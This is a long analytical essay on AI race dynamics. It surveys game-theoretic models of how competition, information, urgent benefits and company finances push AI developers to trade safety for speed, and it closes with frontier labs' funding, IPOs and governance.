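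In the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is level with a rival knows that a small cut in safety could win the race. But public information can also reveal a wide gap, which leaves the leader under less pressure to cut safety. That is why, at an enmity of 0.5, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

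These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's chances. In its model of two states, public information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead makes winning almost certain. When luck matters more, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. The advice to keep capabilities secret therefore applies much less generally than the 2013 model suggests.

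Developers also reveal their progress when they warn about danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed rivals what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". In Ding's model, a rival that sees a warning believes the danger is real but may also conclude that it is falling behind, and speed up. The developers with the most valuable leads lose most when rivals speed up, so they keep quiet more often.

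Ding shows that a developer's voluntary warnings still lower the expected risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, even after accounting for the rival speeding up, if preventing such an accident is the developer's only reason to warn. He has no evidence that the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, but OpenAI has said it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

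### A prize that nobody keeps for ever

The 2013 model has one winner and one prize, but an essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. Rivals copy new methods quickly, so a company that races ahead often speeds them up too. AI products also have few of the network effects (where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others) that would let the first company keep its market. The rapid fall in the cost of matching a given benchmark score supports this view.

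Even a temporary lead can be worth a lot. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which arriving early improves a developer's chance of commercial leadership without guaranteeing it. In the model, three level competitors each have a one-in-three chance, while a developer a year ahead of the other two has a 55 percent chance.

Gan models a race that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Gan assumes that, at full speed, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and presents them as illustrations, not forecasts.

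| Conditions in Gan's model | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, but arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers, and arriving early wins no extra prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
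| One rule sets the same share for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Two forces account for the difference between the first row and the last. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds (the externality), and developers compete for leadership. The contest for leadership accounts for about 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if he removes the externality first. The share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other, so neither percentage is the "true" one.

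The model cannot measure how strong competition is, because Gan set that strength so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. He also leaves out the income from serving customers, which is partly why the common rule nearly stops research. The comparisons between rows are more informative. Halving the advantage of arriving early lengthens the race by 11 months, so it matters a great deal whether Lawfare is right that leads are short-lived.

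Devoting more computing power to safety has a limited effect. When Gan makes every developer devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, developers put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. If only one developer adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down too, but not to the same pace.

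In theory, publishing everything would work better. If all three developers shared their capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. In its model, extra competitors add to the danger even when the industry's total resources are fixed, because dividing those resources among more firms moves some of them from safety to speed.

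### When waiting also improves the product

In the 2013 model, any added safety slows a team down. That is too pessimistic for precautions that barely reduce performance or that help sell a product. But competition can cause haste even when more development time makes an AI model both better and safer. In Qi's model, two firms improve their AI models until they release them, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market.

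Qi's formulas show how much a rival can hasten a release. Suppose the first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market, future profits lose value at 10 percent a year, and each year of work closes about 63 percent of the remaining gap to a perfect model. A firm without a rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91 percent of the best possible quality. With a rival, the first release would come after about 0.7 years, at 51 percent. Both firms would prefer to wait longer, but each would lose too much if the other went first.

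Competition can also cause delay. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk themselves. It also finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are closely related. This is discouraging because frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways.

Racing may also leave rival developers too little time for safety research, even if they all spend generously on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use today's AI models to study how to make AI safe. If capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, so they will have learned less about safety by the time any given level of capability arrives.

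### Rivals who can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, but real companies can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

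A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety. The stable outcomes are then:

- only racing, if *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*);
- either racing or pacing, if *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*;
- only pacing, if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

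The middle range is again a trust dilemma. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, this range runs from 0.5 to 1. In a worked case with these values, two firms that are level earn about 16 percent more if they both pace than if they both race. A firm with a small lead loses only about 1.5 percent by slowing down against a rival determined to race, but that is enough to make it race too.

This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, because firms that care only about profit can sometimes pace themselves. Pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others, or if safety research moved faster. But if safety is already far behind, the leader may do better by racing forever, so firms that wait too long to start cooperating can lose the chance.

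Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that develops a strong model privately can build a lead before its rival notices, and the longer it can hide the model, the more tempting this becomes. Pacing remains stable under any length of concealment only when the risk is high enough. This is a practical problem because frontier developers already have in-house models that are more capable than any they sell.

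*Racing to Ruin* models a race between two firms in which a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm learns too late that the other has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes. The same can happen if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Better monitoring usually helps, but it can tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When trust is moderate, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore make an early stop less stable, while a large one makes it more stable.

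These results are consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous. A developer has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is almost level, and a reason to slow down if it learns that the rival has slowed down.

### Is the race worth winning?

Grace argues that people call AI development an arms race without checking whether winning would be good for the winner. In the arms race, one of three games she compares, a player gives up 1 unit to build weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does.

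Her third game has a 50 percent chance of destruction if anyone builds. If the world survives, a player who built alone still takes the other's 10 units. Each player now does best by doing what the other does. If the other player holds back, building has an expected value of −1, compared with 0 for holding back. If the other player builds, building is worth −6 and holding back is worth −10.

In Grace's example, the chance of destruction determines which game the players are in. Below 45 percent, they are in an arms race. Between 45 and 90 percent, they are in a trust dilemma, and above 90 percent, neither should build, regardless of what the other does. The exact thresholds mean little, since Grace made up the payoffs. But two people can agree about the rules of the game and still disagree about whether to race because one thinks AI is more dangerous.

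A larger catastrophe does not always make players more careful. Suppose destruction cost 1,000 units instead of 10 in the 50 percent game. If the other player builds anyway, building is still better by 4 units, because holding back does not lower the chance of destruction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". But if a second builder raises the chance of destruction by more than 0.4 percentage points, holding back is better. "They will build it anyway" is therefore a good reason to race only if one more racer adds almost nothing to the risk.

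Grace describes a case where a player does best by being careful, even though the rival is racing. She assumes that unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Spending everything on safety reduces a player's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but half of the benefit of that safety work reaches the rival, which outweighs the lost chance. Grace says her models are flawed and that the answer depends on many uncertain numbers. The case fails if the rival ignores the safety research.

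She doubts that competition is as irresistible as people assume. Most countries, for example, have avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. AI is a harder case because so much money already depends on it. Axios reported in July that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to AI.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Unlike the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this one allows a disaster to be much worse than losing to the rival. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they may face a trust dilemma or race, and racing is most likely when the states are nearly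 level. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but the paper's logic does not depend on their motives.

When one state is far ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that the weaker state is more patient if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. In those cases, it avoids using the risky technology unless it catches up.

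Firms may race to AGI even when reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens above a certain market size. As in Grace's game, a firm can want nobody to build the technology and still prefer building it to letting a rival do so.

People in a race do not always act on a calculation of risk and reward. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to a risk that fell on the player who made them. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The planned comparison did not show the expected difference between these groups, and participants' general attitudes to risk did not explain their choices.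 Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind mattered more.

The experiment is very different from decision-making at a real company, and the danger from advanced AI would not fall only on the developer that cut corners. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier race model, has the same limitation. Still, the experiment's results suggest that warning developers about the danger may not slow them down much while they can see a rival pulling ahead.

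## Urgent good causes as a reason not to wait

A developer can feel rushed even when no rival is close. Its staff may believe that their system would limit global warming or cure diseases, and that each month of caution therefore leaves people without help. Such a team hurries for the benefit of strangers, rather than to make sales and avoid layoffs as a startup might. Safety advocates also have strangers' welfare in mind when they ask the team to slow down.

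### A climate deadline

Imagine a team building an AI system to design cheaper batteries for power grids. It expects to finish in five years. In six years, an electricity company will choose between those batteries and gas plants that would run for 40 years. A safety reviewer asks the team to have a person approve each experiment and to give up a faster design whose reasoning nobody can read. With these precautions, the system would work at 80 percent of its speed. (Every number in this example is invented.)

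The team calculates that with the slower system, five years of work would take six and a quarter. The battery design would then arrive three months after the company's decision, and the company would build the gas plants. If the plants emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, they will emit 400 million tonnes over 40 years, and much of it will stay in the air for centuries. To the team, the reviewer is in effect asking for 400 million tonnes of extra emissions in return for only a lower chance of an accident that might never happen.

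The reasoning holds if the facts are right, but a team in a hurry may not check them. The deadline here is fixed, so a delay adds emissions only if the work finishes late. If the precautions slowed the system by 15 percent instead of 20, the work would take 5.9 years and there would be no extra emissions. The electricity company might also agree to wait three months.

The design may not be what delays the project, since batteries also need factories, permits and grid connections. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. If Fleming had made his observation a year later, penicillin might have reached patients just as soon.

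A team working on crops or vaccines could make the same argument as the battery team, so a developer that exempts one good cause from its precautions will find it hard to refuse the next.

### Patients who cannot wait

The people who lose from delay are easier to picture in medicine. Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In September 2026, he wrote that his father had died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Amodei himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

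Yet he told this story in an essay that asks developers to slow down. He thinks developers' choices change the chance of disaster, so he rejects the comparison between building AI and rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. If nothing could change the chance of disaster, waiting would only postpone the cures. Anthropic benefits when people think of AI as a source of cures, so his forecast deserves more caution than his account of his family.

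Medicine often accepts delay for the sake of safety. Grace notes that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many people also died of covid while vaccines went through trials. She suspects that some such caution is excessive, so these precedents don't prove that delaying AI would be wise, but they suggest that a large number of deaths isn't automatically a decisive reason against delay.

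### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a firm is considering a one-year delay. Let

- *B* be the good that the world loses if the whole field moves a year more slowly;
- *r* be the cut in the probability of catastrophe that such a year buys;
- *V* be what a catastrophe would destroy;
- *f* be the share of the firm's delay that slows the whole field;
- *C* be the firm's own loss, in the same units as *B* and *V*.

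If the whole field waited for a year, the world would gain *rV* and lose *B*. One firm's delay slows the field by only a fraction *f* of a year, which shrinks both the gain and the loss, but the firm bears all of *C*. The delay is therefore worthwhile when

*f*(*rV* − *B*) > *C*.

Suppose *B* is one million lives and *V* is eight billion, roughly everyone alive. Then *rV* exceeds *B* when *r* is above 0.0125 percent, or one in 8,000. Suppose also that the delay costs the firm $50 billion. Jones (2023) values an American life at around $10 million in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and at that rate *C* is 5,000 lives. The table shows *f*(*rV* − *B*), the net number of lives the delay saves before subtracting *C*.

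| Cut in risk from a year's delay (*r*) | Whole field slows equally (*f* = 100%) | *f* = 6% | *f* = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −200,000 | −12,000 | −100 |
| 0.02% | 600,000 | 36,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 7 million | 420,000 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 79 million | 4.7 million | 39,500 |

In the top row, the firm should refuse to delay, whatever its rivals do. In the rows for 0.02 and 0.1 percent, the answer depends on *f*. A delay there is worth far more than 5,000 lives if it slows the field by 6 percent of the delay's length, but less than 5,000 if it slows the field by only 0.05 percent.

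Reasonable people could put *r* almost anywhere in this table. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and that a year of safety work would halve it would put *r* at 5 percent, while someone who thinks researchers would learn nothing useful in that year would put it at zero, however large the danger. *B* is uncertain too. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, the threshold for *r* would rise from 0.0125 percent to about 0.8 percent, still far below the 5 percent in the first example.

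Lifland roughly estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would set dangerous capabilities back by two or three days, which makes *f* about 5 to 7 percent. If developers slowed down together, *f* would be much higher, and *C* would be lower because no rival would gain customers. Amodei makes the point about *C* when he says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

Developers often justify not waiting by saying that people need the benefits and that rivals would carry on anyway. These reasons weaken each other. If rivals would carry on at full speed, they would also find most of the cures, so one firm's delay would postpone very few of them. In the formula, *f* multiplies both *B* and *rV*. The need for cures is a strong reason not to delay only for a firm whose delay would slow the field, and such a firm would also have the most influence over the risk.

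### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Grace had also come across less altruistic motives for haste, including a more personal one: some people expect advanced AI to bring very long lives. A short delay would matter little to later generations, but people alive today might die just before advanced AI arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 race model, has since made this a formal argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation.

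His simplest model assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. If building it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 percent is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

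This compares building it now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for waiting, his answer is much more cautious. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, and let *k* be the rate at which safety work lowers it. People die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*k*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

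or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the formula gives the following delays. The last column discounts the future, so that each year of life counts for 3 percent less than the year before.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
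| 30% | 3.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

The model, however, overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people is only about 0.8 percent a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, rather than at an even rate from today. With an initial risk of 20 percent, waiting is worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate only if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, compared with about 0.55 points at the actual death rate. More realistic death rates would therefore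 favour longer delays and make an immediate launch the best choice less often.

Bostrom also thinks a delay would often do most good once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with safety work. He expects this work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, then slow as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then wait for months or a few years before deploying it fully. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a leading developer could use up some of its lead on such a wait, but that current leads are only months long.

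Even people who agreed about the risk would not all want the same launch date. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one, so Bostrom's argument favours an earlier date for them. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Someone who thinks the danger is that high and that close has more to fear from AI than from ordinary causes of death.

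The conclusions are also less firm than the formulas make them look. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises against fixating on the specific numbers. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful developers or into secret military projects.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The AI Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, a figure he says is made up.

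A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year adds 10 percent to consumption but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything. That trade is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, so at some point they should stop running the AI.

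The best time to stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a 4 percent total risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it is best never to start, even when *γ* is 1.

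In his second model, people take a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Benefit of AI | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
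| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

If *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth does not justify much risk, because people who are already fairly rich gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a far greater risk because, as Jones explains, lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction, since both are about whether people live or die. The medical reason for hurrying is therefore much stronger than the economic one, so the battery team would have a better case if its work saved people from deadly heat than if it only made electricity cheaper.

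These limits apply to a single decision to adopt or reject AI, and they don't show that a developer should launch as soon as the risk falls below them. Jones says it may be best to delay while safety work can still lower the risk. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. He reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

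### People who do not exist yet

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he also considered future generations and reached a very different conclusion. As he now summarises the older paper, even a very long delay in developing technology can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

Suppose civilisation could last a billion years, each as good as the next. A one-year delay would then lose one billionth of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. In the inequality, *V* becomes so large that almost any cut in risk justifies waiting, unless the firm's delay has no effect on the field.

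In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. He had planned to add an analysis that included future people but set it aside. A developer that uses his paper to justify speed is therefore relying on a moral assumption that he does not defend.

Discounting the future usually favours waiting longer to launch superintelligence. For people alive today, the main benefit is a life lasting centuries, while the danger is immediate, so discounting shrinks the benefit more than the danger. In the example with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better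 life soon.

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight by lowering the discount rate can either reduce or raise the highest acceptable extinction risk, depending on what AI offers. With infinite consumption and *γ* at 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI only makes people richer, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer.

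The second result supports haste for the sake of future people only if the choice is between taking the risk now and never having the technology. If a slower, safer path would also halve the death rate, but 20 years later, future generations would lose only 20 years of the benefit, and concern for the distant future would again favour waiting.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the first much worse because nobody would be left to carry on, and on that view the acceptable risk is lower than his table allows.

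### What existing and narrower systems can do

People can keep using existing AI while developers slow down work on the most advanced systems, so *B* should include only the benefits that a slowdown would postpone. If a developer delays its next pre-training run by six weeks, biologists and battery designers can still use the current model. Jones mentions that AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery.

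Different ways of slowing down therefore affect patients very differently. A waiting period leaves hospitals and drug companies free to use a new model. Moving computing power from capability research to customers could give medical researchers more capacity. Withholding a finished model directly deprives them of it, as did Claude Fable 5's biology filters. A developer that cares about cures has good reason to object to some of these measures, but not to reject them all.

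A specialised system may also be enough. A program that designs batteries does not need to run a company or break into computers. If the battery team can build such a program, it can avoid most of the danger that worried the reviewer and perhaps still meet its deadline. But a specialised system is not always safe, because one that designs vaccines well might also help somebody design a virus.

Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could change his conclusion. Suppose people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting 10 years does today, and most people could expect to live to see a much safer launch. But he doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical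 trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. Some of these systems could also make waiting more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

A treatment that arrives in three years is too late for someone with a few months to live, whether it comes from a narrow AI system or a general one.

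## Payroll, investors, customers and courts

A company can run out of time too, because it closes when its money runs out. For example, a startup with 40 employees and $6 million in the bank that spends $0.5 million a month would run out of cash in 12 months, a period called its runway. If the founder plans to show the company's AI model to investors in month 9, that leaves three months to close a deal.

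An engineer then asks for four more months to fix a safety problem. The demonstration moves to month 13 and the deal to month 16. To make $6 million last 16 months, the founder has to cut spending to $375,000 a month, a quarter less than before. If nearly all the money goes on salaries, about ten people lose their jobs.

That assumes the founder makes the cuts at the start. Safety problems often appear late, once there is a working model to test, and by then the same four-month delay requires cutting more jobs.

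| When the founder decides to delay | Cash left | Months it must last | Cut in spending | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $6 million | 16 | 25% | 10 |
| After 3 months | $4.5 million | 13 | 31% | 12 |
| After 6 months | $3 million | 10 | 40% | 16 |
| After 9 months | $1.5 million | 7 | 57% | 23 |

The remaining employees must also be able to finish the work on time. Layoffs cannot solve the problem if the project needs all 40 people for 13 months, because that would cost $6.5 million, which is more than the company has.

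A decent founder will feel the loss of those ten jobs keenly, having persuaded these people to join. The founder knows which of them have young children and would have to tell each one in person. Nobody can identify the people the delay would protect, and if the delay works, nobody ever will. People tend to do more for one person they know about than for a larger number they know only as a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

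Suppose the safety problem has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, and the delay would remove that risk. On average, the delay saves a tenth of a life, worth $1 million at Jones's value of $10 million a life. If the ten employees each earn $12,500 a month and take four months to find new work, they lose $500,000 in total. The expected loss to strangers is twice as large, but few founders could face ten colleagues and feel that it mattered more.

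This feeling is partly justified. Employers owe something to the people they hire, and the job losses are certain, while the one in 10,000 figure is a guess. But there are often other options. Showing a model to a few investors is much safer than releasing it, so the founder could hold the demonstration in month 9 and delay only the release. The founder could also try to raise the missing $2 million early by selling shares. If investors valued the company at $20 million before the deal, they would get about 9 percent of it, and the existing owners would bear the cost of the delay instead of the ten employees. Investors may refuse to pay before they have seen the model, but a founder who weighs only the harm to staff against the risk to strangers overlooks the possibility of giving up part of their own stake.

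### More cash and much bigger bills

Large developers also need to know whether they can afford to wait. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before the board approves a launch, a company's finance chief should work out which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what the company would owe its customers, and how the delay would affect its cash, forecasts and employees' pay.

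For the startup, 90 days of spending is a quarter of its cash. Anthropic, by contrast, could pay its bills for more than two years with no revenue, judging by the finances it published in October 2026 before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. It also reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. A 90-day delay to one model, while customers keep paying for the others, would not threaten Anthropic's survival. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the industry's choice as one between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches".

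Anthropic faces greater pressure from its commitments to pay for computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. If, for illustration, it spread those payments evenly over eight years, it would owe $100 billion a year. Its annualized third-quarter revenue is $67 billion. Anthropic can therefore afford a delay, provided its growth doesn't stop for long.

Contracts like these penalise a long pause more than pacing. Anthropic must pay for the chips whether or not it trains a new model on them, so it loses money if they sit idle. But it could use them to serve customers, as in the reallocation Larsen and Dean propose. That works as long as customers want more of the existing models than the company can supply.

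OpenAI depends more on its investors than Anthropic does. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's losses widened sharply in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. By November it was seeking about $30 billion more, partly to pay for infrastructure, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

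Investors often buy shares in these companies because they expect extraordinary growth, and they worry when growth slows. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its revenue had grown 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Growth of 47 percent in three months would be very fast for almost any other company, but *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors were already asking about the slowdown. A listed company also has to report its results every quarter, and a 90-day delay lasts a whole quarter.

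Delaying a stock market listing can hurt investors even when no research slows down. In June, after reports that OpenAI might postpone its listing, shares in the Japanese investment company SoftBank fell by as much as 13 percent. SoftBank expected to own about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, and its shareholders had bet on an early listing.

Employees are investors too. Anthropic let its staff sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Suppose a researcher has $5 million in shares, sells a tenth of them and then argues for a delay that lowers the share price by 10 percent. The researcher loses $450,000 on the remaining shares. But the $500,000 from the sale also makes it easier for the researcher to resign in protest.

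### Do only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier?

Some critics of the industry argue that a frontier developer has no choice but to maximise profit. Staying at the frontier takes billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and very large investors can supply. These backers want a return and can choose where to put their money. A developer that might withhold a finished model to protect strangers is a worse investment than an equally capable one that would sell it. Money and chips therefore go to the less careful developer, and the careful one must become less careful or fall behind. The argument does not assume greed, since a company that cared only about safety would still chase profit if it believed it had to be at the frontier to do any good.

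The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft, which had no board seat but supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to him and to any employees who followed him. Nearly all the staff, many of whom had shares to sell in an upcoming sale, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week.

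The episode is an imperfect test because the board never pointed to a specific danger. It said only that Altman had not been consistently candid. Employees might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence that a model was unsafe.

The critics' argument also assumes too much about investors. To raise money, a developer has to offer a good enough return, which may be well below the highest it could earn. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed the first day 17 percent higher, at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Since investors were willing to pay more than Anthropic had asked, it could probably have promised them somewhat lower profits in return for more caution and still raised the same amount. That willingness can disappear quickly, though. The shares had reached $114.99 earlier that day, according to CBS News, so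 they lost more than 15 percent of their value within hours.

Anthropic also raised this money after warning investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a company can warn of danger without offering to give up any revenue. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic's main business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees, but will not adopt the rest of Amodei's pacing proposals unless the whole industry does.

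This supports the critics, since a company would write that way if it thought investors disliked caution. It might also mean Anthropic would accept more delay than it admits to investors.

### Who can order a delay

Anthropic has given its leaders unusual protection from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they have to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors can therefore choose a costly delay without breaking their duty to shareholders. But the duty doesn't specify how much profit to give up, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it, not the outsiders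 who bear the risk.

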